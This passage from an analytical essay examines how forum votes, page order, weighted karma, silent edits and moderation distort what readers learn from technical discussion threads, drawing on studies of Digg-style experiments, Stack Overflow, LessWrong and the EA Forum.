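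In a follow-up experiment, Hogg and Lerman (2015, *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*) showed vote counts to some participants and hid them from others. They listed the stories either in the same order for everybody or with the most recently voted-for story first. To separate the effects of order and vote counts, they treated the chance of a vote as the chance that someone looks at the story's place in the list, multiplied by the story's appeal. They estimated both from the random-order group, then checked whether stories with high counts got more votes than predicted.

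| What differs between the stories | Votes for the top quarter relative to the bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Position on the page | About 4 times |
| Appeal | About 3 times |
| Visible vote count | About 2 times |

The comparison probably overstates the effect of vote counts. The quarters for position and appeal are ordinary quartiles, but for vote counts Hogg and Lerman divided the range of counts into four equal parts, and counts in the top part were displayed only 165 times out of about 81,000. The twofold difference is therefore between extremes that participants rarely saw, and a typical difference in counts would matter less.

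Visible counts also changed how people read. Among participants who opened any full stories, the average number opened fell from 4.3 to 2.5 when counts were visible. People who had opened a story voted for it 66% of the time with counts and 50% without. Hogg and Lerman argue that the counts made the process more efficient, because participants spent about 20% less time with no detectable drop in how well votes matched the stories' appeal. Reading less to save time may be reasonable when picking interesting news, but it is less attractive in a technical debate, where someone has to read the whole argument to find the mistake.

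### Arrival times on Stack Exchange

On a live site, the effects of score and position are hard to separate because score determines position. Dev and colleagues tried to estimate both in their study of Stack Exchange. To separate influence from quality, they used two variables, called instruments: the time between the question and the answer, and whether the answer was the first, second or third to arrive. An answer posted within ten minutes has longer to collect early votes than an equally good one posted the next day. In the main version of the analysis, early votes are the first 5% of all votes on a question's answers.

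The method requires that arrival has no other link to later votes. Experts might answer faster, for example, so Dev and colleagues adjusted for each author's reputation, which they admit is an imperfect measure of expertise. Someone who answers late can also read the earlier answers and improve on them, or may write only because those answers are poor. Either would link arrival to quality, which the method is supposed to exclude. Because the method uses two instruments for two effects, it also has no spare instrument to use as a check.

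| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Everyday computing | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that ordinary regression overstates the effect of early votes and understates the effect of position. The methods' estimates of the position effect differ widely on the English site but barely differ on the mathematics site. The estimates for both effects shrink when "early" covers more of the voting, which Dev and colleagues take as a sign that the first few votes matter most. Some of that decline is expected, because a later cutoff leaves fewer votes to influence.

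The position estimates have a more serious problem. The paper numbers positions from 1 at the top, so a positive coefficient would normally mean that answers further down gained more votes. Dev and colleagues interpret it as the benefit of a high position, but their main text does not explain the sign. A late answer has yet to receive most of its votes, which could make the coefficient positive even if a high position had no benefit. The estimates therefore can't show how many votes a higher position adds, and the experiments that randomized the order are better evidence for position bias.

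### Objections that arrive late

None of these studies followed objections through a technical thread, so applying their findings to one is an inference. In the invented thread about the probe, the friendly comment has 40 points when the stranger posts her objection two days later. Suppose the top comment gets five times as many readers as one further down, as in Lerman and Hogg's list. If one in ten readers upvotes the friendly comment, more than half of the objection's readers would have to upvote the objection for it to gain points faster than the friendly comment.

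Most of the thread's readers also haven't seen the objection. If another 300 people read the top comment, about 60 will reach the objection. Even if half of those upvote it and the compliment gets no more upvotes, the objection will gain about 30 points and still be below the compliment.

Late comments have a better chance on a site that lowers a comment's score as it ages. With the power of 1.8 used earlier, the objection would outrank the compliment for about its first 18 hours, even with only 4 points, and then drop below it. This helps only if people are still reading. Stack Exchange's default order doesn't adjust for age, so a late answer's rank there depends on votes alone. On any site, readers can find an objection before it rises far in the ranking if the author links to it from the post, or if the stranger writes it as a reply to the top comment.

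A low score is therefore weak evidence against an objection that was posted late. It is stronger evidence against one posted in the first hour, since many people probably read it and chose not to upvote it. A late objection that reached the top without help from a link or a prominent parent comment probably convinced an unusually large share of its readers.

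## What a vote measures: quality, agreement and the standing of voters

The vote totals in the probe thread would be hard to interpret even if every reader had seen both the compliment and the objection and had voted without looking at the scores. One reader might upvote the compliment because she agrees with it, another because he likes its author, and a third because he wants the researcher to notice the question in it. Each upvote adds one point, so later readers can't tell these reasons apart from the total.

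Forum rules let a vote mean several things. Under the EA Forum's voting guidelines, users may upvote a post because it adds something to the conversation, because others should imitate it, because more people should see it, or because they generally like it. The guidelines tell users not to upvote just because they like the author, or use a strong vote to express agreement or disagreement. One LessWrong user described voting by roughly multiplying how glad they were that someone had written a comment by how much they agreed with it. Such a voter can give an excellent comment they half agree with the same support as a mediocre one they fully agree with.

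### Broad appeal

A score also depends on how many people feel able to judge the post. Suppose 1,000 people read a post about the forum's fonts and 100 upvote it, while only 80 people can follow a technical post and 60 upvote it. The post about fonts scores 40 points higher, even though only 10% of its readers upvoted it, compared with 75% of the people who could follow the technical post.

In the EA Forum discussion *Forum karma overrates some posts*, a member of the forum's team argued that a debate about fonts could easily get more attention than a more important one about fact-checking, because everyone who uses the site has an opinion on how it looks. Another commenter pointed out that a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same total as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. The total therefore doesn't show how many people voted or how much they disagreed.

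A third commenter thought high karma was a good sign of quality, but that low karma didn't reliably show a post lacked it, since a niche post may have had few readers. That seems about right for someone choosing what to read. The team member also said karma's main purpose was to order the front page, and wasn't worried if karma failed to track a post's impact.

Some votes don't even reflect what the voter enjoyed. One user in the same discussion mostly reads posts about the community, because they take less energy, but gives almost all their upvotes to technical posts to encourage people to read them.

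### Agreement, and the fear of being outnumbered

In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) asked members of political subreddits which opinions they would post or upvote. The "spiral of silence" is a theory that people who think they hold a minority view keep quiet, which makes the view look rarer and silences more of the people who hold it. The final sample had 439 responses from 58 people in the United States, covering twelve subreddits and topics such as abortion, affirmative action and military spending.

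Participants picked the side they agreed with on each topic and estimated whether most members of the subreddit agreed with them. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to post that view and how likely they were to upvote someone else's comment expressing it. A view was "congruent" if the participant thought the majority shared it and "incongruent" if they thought the majority was neutral or opposed.

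Participants said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of congruent views and 65.4% of incongruent ones, although they agreed with all of them. This suggests that some people withhold votes even from their own opinions when they feel outnumbered. The comparison doesn't show how much less often people upvote views they disagree with.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The average gap was 0.7 points on the seven-point scale, but it shrank to about 0.2 when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for strength of agreement and for differences between people and between subreddits. The remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and they had not planned the upvote analysis before collecting the data. The result for strength of agreement was much clearer. When agreement was one standard deviation stronger, the likelihood of upvoting tended to be almost half a point higher.

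The upvoting rates reported in the survey would distort a score only moderately by themselves. Suppose 60 of a thread's 100 readers hold one view and 40 hold the other, everyone knows which view is more common, and someone has posted an equally good comment for each side. If people upvote only the comment they agree with, at these rates, the two comments get about 50 and 26 upvotes. The minority has 40% of the readers and 34% of the upvotes. Downvotes make the distortion much larger. If a third of each side also downvotes the other side's comment, the final scores are about 37 and 6.

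Fear of being outnumbered seems to affect posting more than voting. Participants were likely to post only 27.9% of their incongruent views. (For congruent views the paper gives both 47.2% and 52.8%, which add up to 100%, so one is presumably the share they would not post.) But they would probably upvote 53.3% of the incongruent views they were unwilling to post, so votes capture some support that is missing from the comments. Participants were less willing to post minority views in subreddits where moderators removed more posts, and more willing where they thought the members were diverse. Neither factor had a detectable link to the gap in upvoting.

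All of this evidence comes from people saying what they would do. Zhao and colleagues chose the subjects because the theory predicts silence on moral questions. Programmers may feel no pressure to stay silent when they vote on a bug fix. A dispute over whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe is closer to the survey's topics.

### LessWrong's second vote

LessWrong tried to separate agreement from approval in 2022. In an early trial, *Open thread Jan 2022 vote experiment* (2022), comments had ratings for qualities such as "Truth" and "Aim" beside their karma. One user expected that they would write worse comments if they were constantly thinking about how to make them look true, clear and well-aimed, and asked for a setting to hide everything except karma.

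The version that LessWrong adopted later that year has two votes. Readers use the karma vote to show whether they want to see more comments like the one they are voting on, and the agreement vote to show whether they agree with its content. Only the karma vote affects where a comment appears on the page and its author's karma total. The EA Forum added the same feature two months later.

On both sites, the new vote covered comments but not posts. In the probe thread, readers could now upvote the stranger's objection for being careful and use the new vote to disagree with it. The post's 120 points would still be ambiguous, since some voters may have believed the 95% figure and others may only have been grateful that someone had built a probe.

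Some users disliked the addition of a separate vote for agreement. A comment can contain several claims, so it may be unclear which of them people disagree with. One user preferred having no button for disagreement, because people then had to write a reply explaining what was wrong. Another saw +8 karma and −9 agreement on a comment and couldn't work out what readers had meant. These totals could come from people who thought the comment was useful but wrong, or from two groups who each used only one of the votes.

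On the EA Forum, a user objected that a separate agreement vote was pointless, because nobody would want to draw attention to a comment they strongly disagreed with. Other users replied that the objection was a good example of a comment they disagreed with but thought deserved attention, and gave it upvotes and disagreement votes.

Comments like that seem to be exceptions. Later in 2022, an EA Forum user searched the forum's comments for ones where the two totals diverged, and found that karma and agreement were strongly related overall. A reader noticed that the comments with the most agreement were all defenses against criticism, mostly of the movement's leaders or their actions.

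One explanation is that voters don't really separate the two judgments, and think a comment is a better contribution because they agree with it. Another is that true comments tend to be both more useful and more convincing, in which case good voting would produce the same correlation. A third user suggested that much of it came from differences in how many people had read each comment. Suppose 50 people read one comment and 500 read another, and in both cases a tenth upvote it and a different tenth agree with it. The first comment gets 5 points on each score and the second gets 50 on each, so the two scores rise together even though no voter has confused agreement with quality.

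Using the share of positive votes instead of the totals would remove most of the effect of readership. Choosing between the other two explanations is harder because it requires knowing which comments were right. Comments with a calculation or a forecast would be a reasonable place to start, since someone can check them later. If voters confuse agreement with quality, a popular mistake should get more karma than an equally careful comment that was correct but unpopular.

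### The author's name

In *Rats just wanna have fun*, the user DirectedEvolution (2026) spent a weekend using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to look for patterns in which LessWrong posts get high karma. Topic and surface features of the language explained only a little of the variation in karma, while the author's identity explained "quite a bit more". Together, these attributes accounted for about half of how readers received a post.

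Well-known authors on LessWrong could get more karma for several reasons. They may write better posts, which would score well even if the site hid every name. They may also have followers who open whatever they publish, which brings in more votes even if no reader votes more generously. And readers may trust a familiar author and check the argument less carefully. Only the last of these is a bias in judgment, and it is hard to distinguish from the others by analyzing past scores.

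DirectedEvolution also found that most authors don't improve with experience, except perhaps the most prolific. This counts a little against the idea that reputation drives karma, since an author's reputation usually grows over the years and their scores should too. But early readers preferred dense technical topics, philosophy and statistics, while in recent years readers have given more karma to posts about health, AI and threats to humanity's survival. An author who kept writing about statistics could have improved and become better known without getting more karma.

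Author identity can also seem to matter more than topic because there are far more authors than topics. If 200 authors write 1,000 posts and the scores are random, author identity will still "explain" about 20% of the variation (199/999), because each author's average partly reflects chance differences in that author's few posts. Topic has far fewer categories, so this effect inflates its share much less. A fair comparison has to correct for the number of categories or test how well each factor predicts posts that the analyst set aside beforehand.

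An experiment could isolate the effect of an author's name by showing the same post to some readers with the name and to others without it. In a small field, though, many readers would recognize the author from the style or the subject.

### Votes of unequal weight

On LessWrong, votes from people with more karma count for more, so voters' standing directly affects the score. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* list the same values, some of which are below.

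| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Above 100 karma, a voter needs about ten times as much karma to add three or four points to a strong vote. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, an EA Forum user was alarmed that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. A strong vote worth 16 is the maximum in the table, but another user noted that nobody on the EA Forum had 25,000 karma at the time, so the strongest vote there was worth 9.

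Howard (2025), in *Poll*, asked EA Forum users whether vote power should increase with karma. Howard's own strong votes were worth 6 points, while those of a user with between 10 and 100 karma were worth 2. If three users with Howard's vote power strongly downvote a comment and eight users with the lower vote power strongly upvote it, the comment ends up at −2, although eight of its eleven voters approved.

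How often people use strong votes may matter as much as how much karma they have. A user with 100 karma who always casts strong votes adds 3 points each time, while an ordinary vote from the most senior user adds 2. One reply to Howard's *Poll* proposed counting no more than a third of the votes on each side as strong when deciding whether to hide a comment. Downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 would then count as 9, 2 and 2.

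Agreement votes are weighted too. Soon after LessWrong introduced them, a user saw a single vote take a comment to −10 on agreement, which is the weight of a strong vote from someone with between 25,000 and 50,000 karma. The number of votes is a useful check on such totals. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for LessWrong, shows the ratio of people who agreed to people who disagreed. In one example, a total of 19 came from ten who agreed and one who disagreed.

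The weights also make old scores hard to compare with new ones. LessWrong added the choice between ordinary and strong votes in June 2018. The EA Forum introduced both strong votes and extra weight for some users when it relaunched late that year, and it apparently never recalculated earlier scores. A score of thirteen on an old EA Forum comment usually means that thirteen more people voted up than down, but two people could produce the same score on a new comment.

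Vote weights may also explain part of the author effect. One EA Forum user said that posts there start with the author's own strong upvote. A post by someone with 25,000 karma would then start at 10 points and a newcomer's at 1. If LessWrong posts start the same way, the author's identity would predict some of a post's karma even if readers ignored names.

The main argument for weighting is that people who have written many well-received posts are likely to be good judges of other people's posts. An EA Forum staff member who replied to Howard said weighted voting helped keep moderation manageable, and that posts with negative scores usually deserved them. Weights also make fake accounts less useful. To match one strong vote worth 10 points, a cheat would need ten new accounts, or five with 10 karma each. But fake accounts can upvote one another until they reach 10 karma, unless moderators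 catch them.

Karma measures activity as well as judgment. Someone who gains 2 points from each of 500 comments has the same voting power as someone who gains 100 from each of ten posts. Critics worry that the system entrenches popular opinions, because people who express them gain karma and can then use their greater voting power to reward others who agree. People who dislike the system may leave, as one critic largely had, so a poll of the remaining users will tend to overstate its popularity.

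The table suggests that this feedback is real but limited. Suppose a forum has two groups, of 67 and 33 people, who upvote only their own side with ordinary votes. Comments from the larger group initially get about twice as many points. Its members reach 1,000 karma after about 15 comments each, and their votes double in value. Their comments then get four times as many points as the smaller group's. The ratio returns to two to one when the smaller group's members also reach 1,000 karma, after about 30 comments each. If everyone then switches to strong votes, the larger group's are worth 7 points and the smaller group's 6, which raises the ratio to about 2.4 to 1. Most of the larger group's advantage comes from having more people who vote by allegiance, and giving everyone equal votes wouldn't change that. The model doesn't account for people who leave during the four-to-one period. *EigenKarma*,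 a prototype by volunteers, replaces the shared score with karma calculated separately for each reader, based on whom that reader has upvoted.

Nobody seems to have tested whether high-karma users judge arguments better or whether the weights entrench established views. The staff member and the critics both relied on their impressions of the site. The forums could use their voting records to recalculate past scores with every vote counted equally and see how often the order of comments changes. The argument over weights matters little if the order rarely changes. If it changes often, blind ratings by specialists could help show which order is better.

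## What happens when a text changes after people have voted and replied

Votes and replies stay on a page after its text changes, even though the people who left them were judging the earlier version. In the probe thread, the post's 120 points and the stranger's objection remained after the researcher replaced the 95% claim.

Suppose a post claims that a caching method always makes a program faster, and it gets 80 upvotes. A commenter then shows that the method slows programs down when they handle many small files. The author changes "always" to "usually" without saying so, and another 20 people upvote the post. The page now shows 100 points beside the weaker claim, although 80 of those votes were for the original claim. The weaker claim would have earned 80 points if three quarters of the first 80 voters had also upvoted it, but only 40 if a quarter had.

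View counts would narrow this down a little. If 1,000 people read the first version and 500 read the second, 8% of the first group upvoted the strong claim and 4% of the second upvoted the weak one. At 4%, 1,500 readers would have given the post 60 points. But the later readers also saw a score of at least 80, and the earlier ones may have included more of the author's followers, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

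The edit does more harm to the commenter. If 12 early readers upvoted the comment and 15 later readers downvote it as a misreading of "usually", the comment ends up at −3 even though its writer found the mistake.

A score can also be too low for the current text. A post that got 30 downvotes for a bug keeps them after the author fixes the bug, and readers may never return to see the corrected version. One EA Forum user added a bounty and clearer instructions to a question, but most people had probably already seen the first version on the front page, so the user had to write another post to bring them back.

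Stack Exchange partly solves this problem by letting voters withdraw or change their votes after someone edits the post. Otherwise, each vote locks after about five minutes. This helps only if voters come back and notice the change. It also gives people a reason to make a pointless edit to unlock their own vote.

### Corrections, silent edits, deletions and old answers

An announced correction does the least damage. If the researcher in the probe thread had written "I originally said 95%, but a commenter found overlapping test data, and the right figure is 75%", the student would have understood the stranger's objection at once. The 120 points would still include votes for both versions, but she would know to discount them.

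A silent edit is a change of substance that readers aren't told about, and sometimes someone other than the author makes it. In 2016, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, admitted to modifying users' comments that were aimed at him (Fortune, 2016). The altered comments appeared under those users' names. Huffman called the edits a mistake and said they had since been fixed.

Readers can't tell from a plain "edited" label whether the argument changed, because a corrected comma and a reversed conclusion get the same label. Many edits have nothing to do with the argument. In June 2020, for example, Stack Overflow automatically edited 338,622 posts to fit a new formatting standard.

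When a user deletes a comment or a moderator removes it, the replies may remain. A reply such as "No, that fails if the list is empty" is useless to a reader who can't see what "that" was. Hacker News tries not to delete a user's entire history because doing so would "gut the threads" the user had taken part in.

A text can also become misleading because nobody updates it. One Stack Overflow answer about where to load JavaScript libraries from had a score of 150. The people who upvoted it in 2009 may all have been right, but in 2014 a visitor who had found it through Google complained in a comment that the information was badly out of date and less useful than it had been in 2009.

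### What readers can see on six sites

| Site | How long authors can edit | Earlier versions | What tells readers about a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | No fixed limit | Public | Revision history with dates and editors |
| Stack Exchange comments | A short period | Not public | Little, so the period is short |
| Wikipedia talk pages | No fixed limit | Public | Marks that the author is expected to add |
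| arXiv | No fixed limit, through new versions | Public | Version numbers and dates |
| Hacker News | A few hours | Not public | Moderators handle later changes by hand |
| Reddit | No fixed limit for text; titles are permanent | Not public | "Edited" label after the first few minutes |
| LessWrong | No fixed limit | Public for a set of revised essays; wider access planned | History icon; marks on comments about older versions |

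Of these sites, Stack Exchange keeps the fullest edit history for its main posts. Anyone with more than 2,000 reputation points (the site's equivalent of karma) can edit another person's answer, and others can suggest edits for review. The history shows who changed what and when, but readers have to open it, and many edits have no explanation. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, counted about 13.7 million edits to code on Stack Overflow between 2008 and 2022, and 69% had no message explaining their purpose.

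The comments often contain the missing explanation for an edit. *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to recommend code maintenance changes* (2020) uses them to explain edits because comments are more common and more descriptive. Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom (2026), in *RAG-Reflect*, used a language model to judge whether a particular comment led to a particular edit. It found 74% of the true links, and 81% of the links it identified were correct. A site could use such a model to put "this comment led to a correction" beside an objection that now looks puzzling, although about one such note in five would be wrong.

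Under Wikipedia's guidelines for talk pages, where editors discuss articles, people can freely correct a comment for a short while after posting it if no one has replied. Once someone has replied, the author should strike through deleted words, underline new ones and preferably add a new date. The software doesn't enforce this. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, drafted requirements for a comment-editing tool that specifically left out an "edited" label. A reader who suspects an unmarked change can check the page history.

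arXiv, the site where many researchers post papers before or instead of journal publication, treats each revision as a separate numbered version. A citation can point to version 1 even after version 3 appears, so a critic's objection stays connected to the text it was about. A link without a version number leads to the newest text, however, and readers may not check whether a criticism concerned an older one.

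LessWrong built a version system when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released new editions of two books of Yudkowsky's essays and the site updated its copies. The developer explained that a significant fraction of the comments discussed wording or problems that the new editions had changed. Readers could open the old versions through an icon beside the date, and the site marked comments made on those versions.

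The design distinguishes three kinds of edit. A major update marks old comments as outdated, a minor update adds something subscribers should hear about, and a patch fixes a typo without notifying anyone. If authors classify their own edits, they can hide a change by calling it a patch, although a link to the earlier version would still show the original. The developer planned to offer the system to all users soon, but it isn't clear from the announcement what readers can see on ordinary posts and comments today. A post without a history icon may still have been edited.

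### How often corrections reach the answer

Because Stack Overflow keeps old versions and publishes its data, researchers can check what happens after a commenter points out a problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, collected 52,177 answers with comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". A quarter of the answers they first checked by hand were not obsolete, so they kept sampling until they had 669 that were.

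Users had updated 20.5% of those answers and added a new answer in 6.3% of cases. The updates came an average of 119 days after the comment. In that time, an answer that gets one upvote a week would collect 17 more, even though a commenter had already called it obsolete. In the larger set, askers had accepted 44.1% of the answers, and Zhang and colleagues found no case in which the asker later accepted a different or updated answer instead.

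The 20.5% figure may be too low because of how the study selected threads. It excluded any thread in which the keyword from the comment also appeared in the question or an answer, to avoid discussions that were about obsolete technology from the start. If this filter was applied to the latest text, it would have removed any thread where an author responded to the comment by adding "this function is now deprecated". The sample also misses obsolete answers that nobody has complained about, and people are presumably even less likely to update those.

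Another of their counts doesn't depend on complaints. Documents called RFCs define internet protocols, and new RFCs often replace old ones. Of 10,793 answers that mentioned a replaced RFC, only 611 (5.7%) had an update reflecting the new one.

In the larger set, 58.4% of answers drew a comment about obsolescence within 24 hours of posting, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half were probably obsolete from the start. But that set includes the false alarms. If a quarter of the 52,177 were false alarms, the share of truly obsolete answers flagged within a day would be about 45% if all the false alarms came within that day, and about 78% if they all came later. Either way, a large share of the problem is mistakes that commenters caught quickly, rather than good answers that aged.

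Leaving an old answer unchanged can be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues judged that 63.8% of the obsolete answers they examined still worked for people using older software. Replacing the old solutions would leave those people without help, so the researchers suggest labelling each answer with the software versions it applies to.

Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang (2023), in *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*, read 1,221 comments on 384 answers and classed about half as requests for an update, such as bug reports or questions about missing details. Users addressed 55.3% of these requests within 24 hours, but 36.5% were still unaddressed after a year. Users addressed the other 8% or so between the first day and the end of the year, so a request still open after a day had less than a one in five chance of being addressed within the year.

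*SOTorrent* (2018), a dataset that tracks the versions of Stack Overflow posts, also shows that most edits come early, with 78.2% made on the day of posting. Post authors make 87.4% of all edits. In a sample of 50 posts with comments just before or after an edit, the comments and edits were clearly related in 34. One answerer edited an answer three times within 35 minutes in response to the asker's comments.

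This timing limits how much edits distort scores on Stack Overflow. An answer that collects votes for ten years gets most of them after its first day, so most of its voters see the text after the early edits. Edits can distort the score more on a forum post that gets most of its votes in two days, because an edit in the second week comes after nearly everyone has voted.

Some reported figures are much lower. Shanto and colleagues, citing work by Soni and Nadi, write that about 5% of comments lead to edits. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) gives a similar figure, 4.6%, but for the share of answers that users edit after any comment. These are different measures. If an answer has ten comments and one of them leads to an edit, 10% of the comments led to an edit, but 100% of the answers were edited.

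Neither figure necessarily contradicts Sheikhaei and colleagues, whose percentages cover only comments that ask for something. Most other comments give nobody a reason to edit. An answerer can also address a request for details by replying instead of editing the answer. Bappon, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback*, repeat that around one third of useful feedback goes unaddressed, but the figure comes from earlier research, so it isn't a separate measurement.

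Comments that never lead to an edit could still warn readers who see them, but Stack Overflow normally shows only five comments under an answer, favoring those with higher scores, and has hidden millions of others. Sheikhaei and colleagues found that votes didn't distinguish update requests from other comments, so votes don't make a warning more likely to be among the five shown. Some users think comments should be temporary "Post-It" notes for improving the answer, according to *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough* (2019). That would be reasonable if people reliably moved corrections into the answers.

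Even an accepted correction can take years to appear. Shanto and colleagues describe a 2011 answer that used a Python module called "compiler". A commenter warned in December 2018 that Python 3 had dropped the module and named the replacement. The answer did not change until September 2022, although the fix took only a few words.

### Whether edits make answers better

More edits don't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Zhang and others studied revisions to C and C++ code on Stack Overflow, using a scanner that looks for known kinds of security weakness. In data from 2018, only 41.8% of flawed pieces of code with three or more revisions improved, compared with 30.1% of those with one.

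Jallow and Bugiel repeated the analysis with data from 2022 and found shares of only 3.1% and 7.4%. Users had never revised 80.6% of the flawed code, compared with 69% in the original study.

The replication is good evidence that the original numbers are fragile, but weaker evidence that edits became less useful. Jallow and Bugiel also used a newer version of the scanner and had to replace the method for recognising C and C++ code. The number of flawed pieces rose by 158%, while those long enough to analyse rose by only 30%, which suggests that the new setup flags more problems. If it flags weaknesses that nobody knew about at the time of the edits, the share of edits that appear to help will fall even if editors are as careful as before.

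Both analyses are also observational. People may revise code more often because it is popular or because it was especially bad to begin with, so comparing code revised once with code revised three times doesn't show what two more revisions would do. A scanner also doesn't measure whether an edit made the explanation clearer.

Jallow and Bugiel found comments about security on about 3.1 million posts, but only 3% of those posts had an edit whose message mentioned a security fix. The share that received a security fix is probably higher, since most edits have no message to search. Also, not every comment that mentions security is a valid complaint.

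Some researchers want language models to make the missing edits. Bappon and colleagues built a browser plugin that reads the comments under an answer and uses them to rewrite it. In a survey of 58 practitioners, 84.5% said they would adopt or recommend the plugin. But its prompt requires the model to apply a requested change even if the change looks wrong, and to follow the later comment when two conflict. The plugin can therefore add an error to a correct answer if a mistaken commenter posts last.

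The test material also favored the tool. Bappon and colleagues compared its rewrites with edits that people had made, and left out requests that nobody had acted on. The tool would be most useful for those neglected requests, but they may be harder to act on or less often correct. A reader using the plugin would also see the original answer's score beside text that no voter had judged.

None of these studies measures how often silent edits mislead readers. They count recorded edits on a site where anyone can look up the earlier text, and that data doesn't show whether readers were misled. An experiment could show people the same thread in three forms, with the original claim, an unmarked correction and a marked one, and ask them whether the objection in the replies was justified. Comparing their answers for the two corrected versions would show how much the missing notice matters.

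### How freely people should be able to edit

The strongest reason to allow editing is that people make mistakes, and later readers are usually better off finding the right answer at the top than a wrong answer with a correction forty comments down. A strict time limit on edits can leave even a typo uncorrected. One user of Stack Exchange's photography site noticed after about five hours that a typo had changed "now" to "not" and reversed the meaning of a comment. The editing period had ended, so the user could only add another comment.

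Privacy is another reason. Someone may have posted an employer's name or an opinion that could now get them into trouble, and a public revision history would keep it available. The Hacker News moderator, dang, says the site deletes comments for people nearly every day, and describes the policy as balancing the community's interest in history against the individual's need for protection. A site that makes earlier versions public also needs a way to remove private details from them, as Wikipedia has.

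People may also post more readily if they know they can fix things later. One EA Forum user suggested labelling posts as "newly submitted" for about a week, partly to calm fears about sharing thoughts. Readers would expect changes during that week, and the author could then repost a more or less final version. This seems plausible but is only a suggestion.

The arguments against unlimited editing come mostly from people who run forums. dang says users come back to change the meaning of threads, sometimes maliciously to make those who replied look bad, and "not even that rarely". *Timeframe to edit posts or to add further posts should be longer*, a discussion of WordPress's support forums, raises the same concern and adds that subscribers get an email about a new reply but not about an edit. In *Expand the edit window?* (2021), users of the forum MetaFilter complained that others were already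 adding and removing whole sentences during a period meant for fixing typos. Moderators and regular users are well placed to notice abuse, but they remember the bad cases and can't say what share of edits are abusive.

Many sites compromise by letting users edit freely for a short period. Discourse forums allow five minutes by default, according to *How do I view the Edit History?*, and later edits appear in a history that readers can open. Jason Kottke's blog allows ten minutes and then locks the comment. As *A Little Comments Check-In* explains, clicking the blog's "Edited" label brings up the original text, which Reddit's label doesn't do. Adobe's customer forum allows an hour, and a representative defends the limit in *Can't we edit our posts anymore?* (2026) as a way to keep replies in context. Hacker News allows a few hours, and also lets users delay their comments by up to ten minutes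 so they can fix them before anyone else sees them.

The operators chose these limits by judgment, and dang says the length is debatable. The *SOTorrent* figures give some support to a short period, since most edits happen on the first day. They don't show whether five minutes is better than five hours, because a dataset of edits doesn't record which ones confused readers.

Limiting edits according to what other people have done makes more sense than using a time limit alone. If nobody has replied after three hours, the author can still change the comment without making anyone look foolish. That stops being true once someone replies, even if the reply comes within a minute. Wikipedia's guidelines take this approach to replies. The software would also have to handle replies sent while the author is still editing, for instance by accepting whichever person saves first and warning the other.

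Votes are harder to use as a trigger for restricting edits. In the probe thread, three friends voted within ten minutes, so a ban on edits after the first vote would have stopped the researcher from fixing even a typo. If the site had only required her to mark changes of substance, she would have had to add one sentence. The site could also show how many of the 120 points came before the correction. Later readers would learn more from that than from an "edited" label, and nobody would have to vote again.

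Commenters can already protect themselves by quoting the text they object to. If the stranger had quoted the sentence with the 95% figure, the student would have understood the objection two years later, however the researcher had edited the post. One LessWrong user defended free editing by arguing that anyone who cares about the original words can quote them. But quoting protects only people who expect the text to change, and a quotation doesn't prove that the author wrote those words, whereas a public earlier version does.

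## How moderation and feedback decide who is heard

A thread contains only the objections that somebody wrote and nobody removed. Even a reader who corrected perfectly for early votes, page order and later edits would know nothing about the missing comments. In the probe thread, a moderator deleted a good counterexample. The stranger's objection could easily have been missing too, if the stranger had seen the compliments, decided an argument wasn't worth the trouble and closed the page without posting.

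Reluctance to comment does the most harm to objections that few people can make. Suppose anyone who spots a mistake has a 30% chance of posting about it, and something about the forum lowers this to 10%. If fifty readers can see the mistake, at least one will almost certainly still point it out. If five can see it, the chance that anyone does falls from 83% to 41%, and if only one can, it falls from 30% to 10%. A mistake like the one in the probe thread is closer to the last case, because readers can find it only by checking the data.

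### Removals, queues and posting limits

Moderators can remove many posts without readers noticing. In November 2016, the moderators of r/worldnews, a large subreddit for international news, let through only 46% of posts from a group of tabloid sites, and people browsing the subreddit had no sign that the rest existed. A ban goes further than a removal because it prevents whatever the person would have written later, good or bad.

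Some users need a moderator's approval before anyone else sees what they write. In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?*, Isha Yiras Hashem (2026) says she didn't reply to what she read on LessWrong because she expected to wait more than a week for approval. She also says that a post disappears if moderators don't approve it, so she published her complaint on another forum at the same time. LessWrong then approved it, which she admits rather undermines her argument. Delay matters even when a post is approved. Most readers of the probe thread had moved on within two days, so hardly anyone would have seen an objection held for a week.

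Other forums let people post but limit how often. In *Why I'm leaving discuss.python.org*, a participant in the Python programming language's forum says that an eight-hour wait between posts ended a discussion about voting within a few days. The discussion may have been dying down anyway. The participant also expected a 12-hour wait to work like a 24-hour one for most people, presumably because they would often be asleep or at work when they could next post.

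Low karma can automatically limit how often a user may comment, as it has on LessWrong since 2023. Suppose a site allows one comment a day from anyone whose last 20 comments have a total score below zero. A user with 19 comments at 1 point each and one at −20 falls under the limit. With LessWrong's vote weights, three people whose strong votes are worth 7 points each could push that comment from 1 point to −20. The user could then answer an author only once a day, while the author could reply at any time. A site can reduce this risk by applying the limit only when many different people have downvoted the user.

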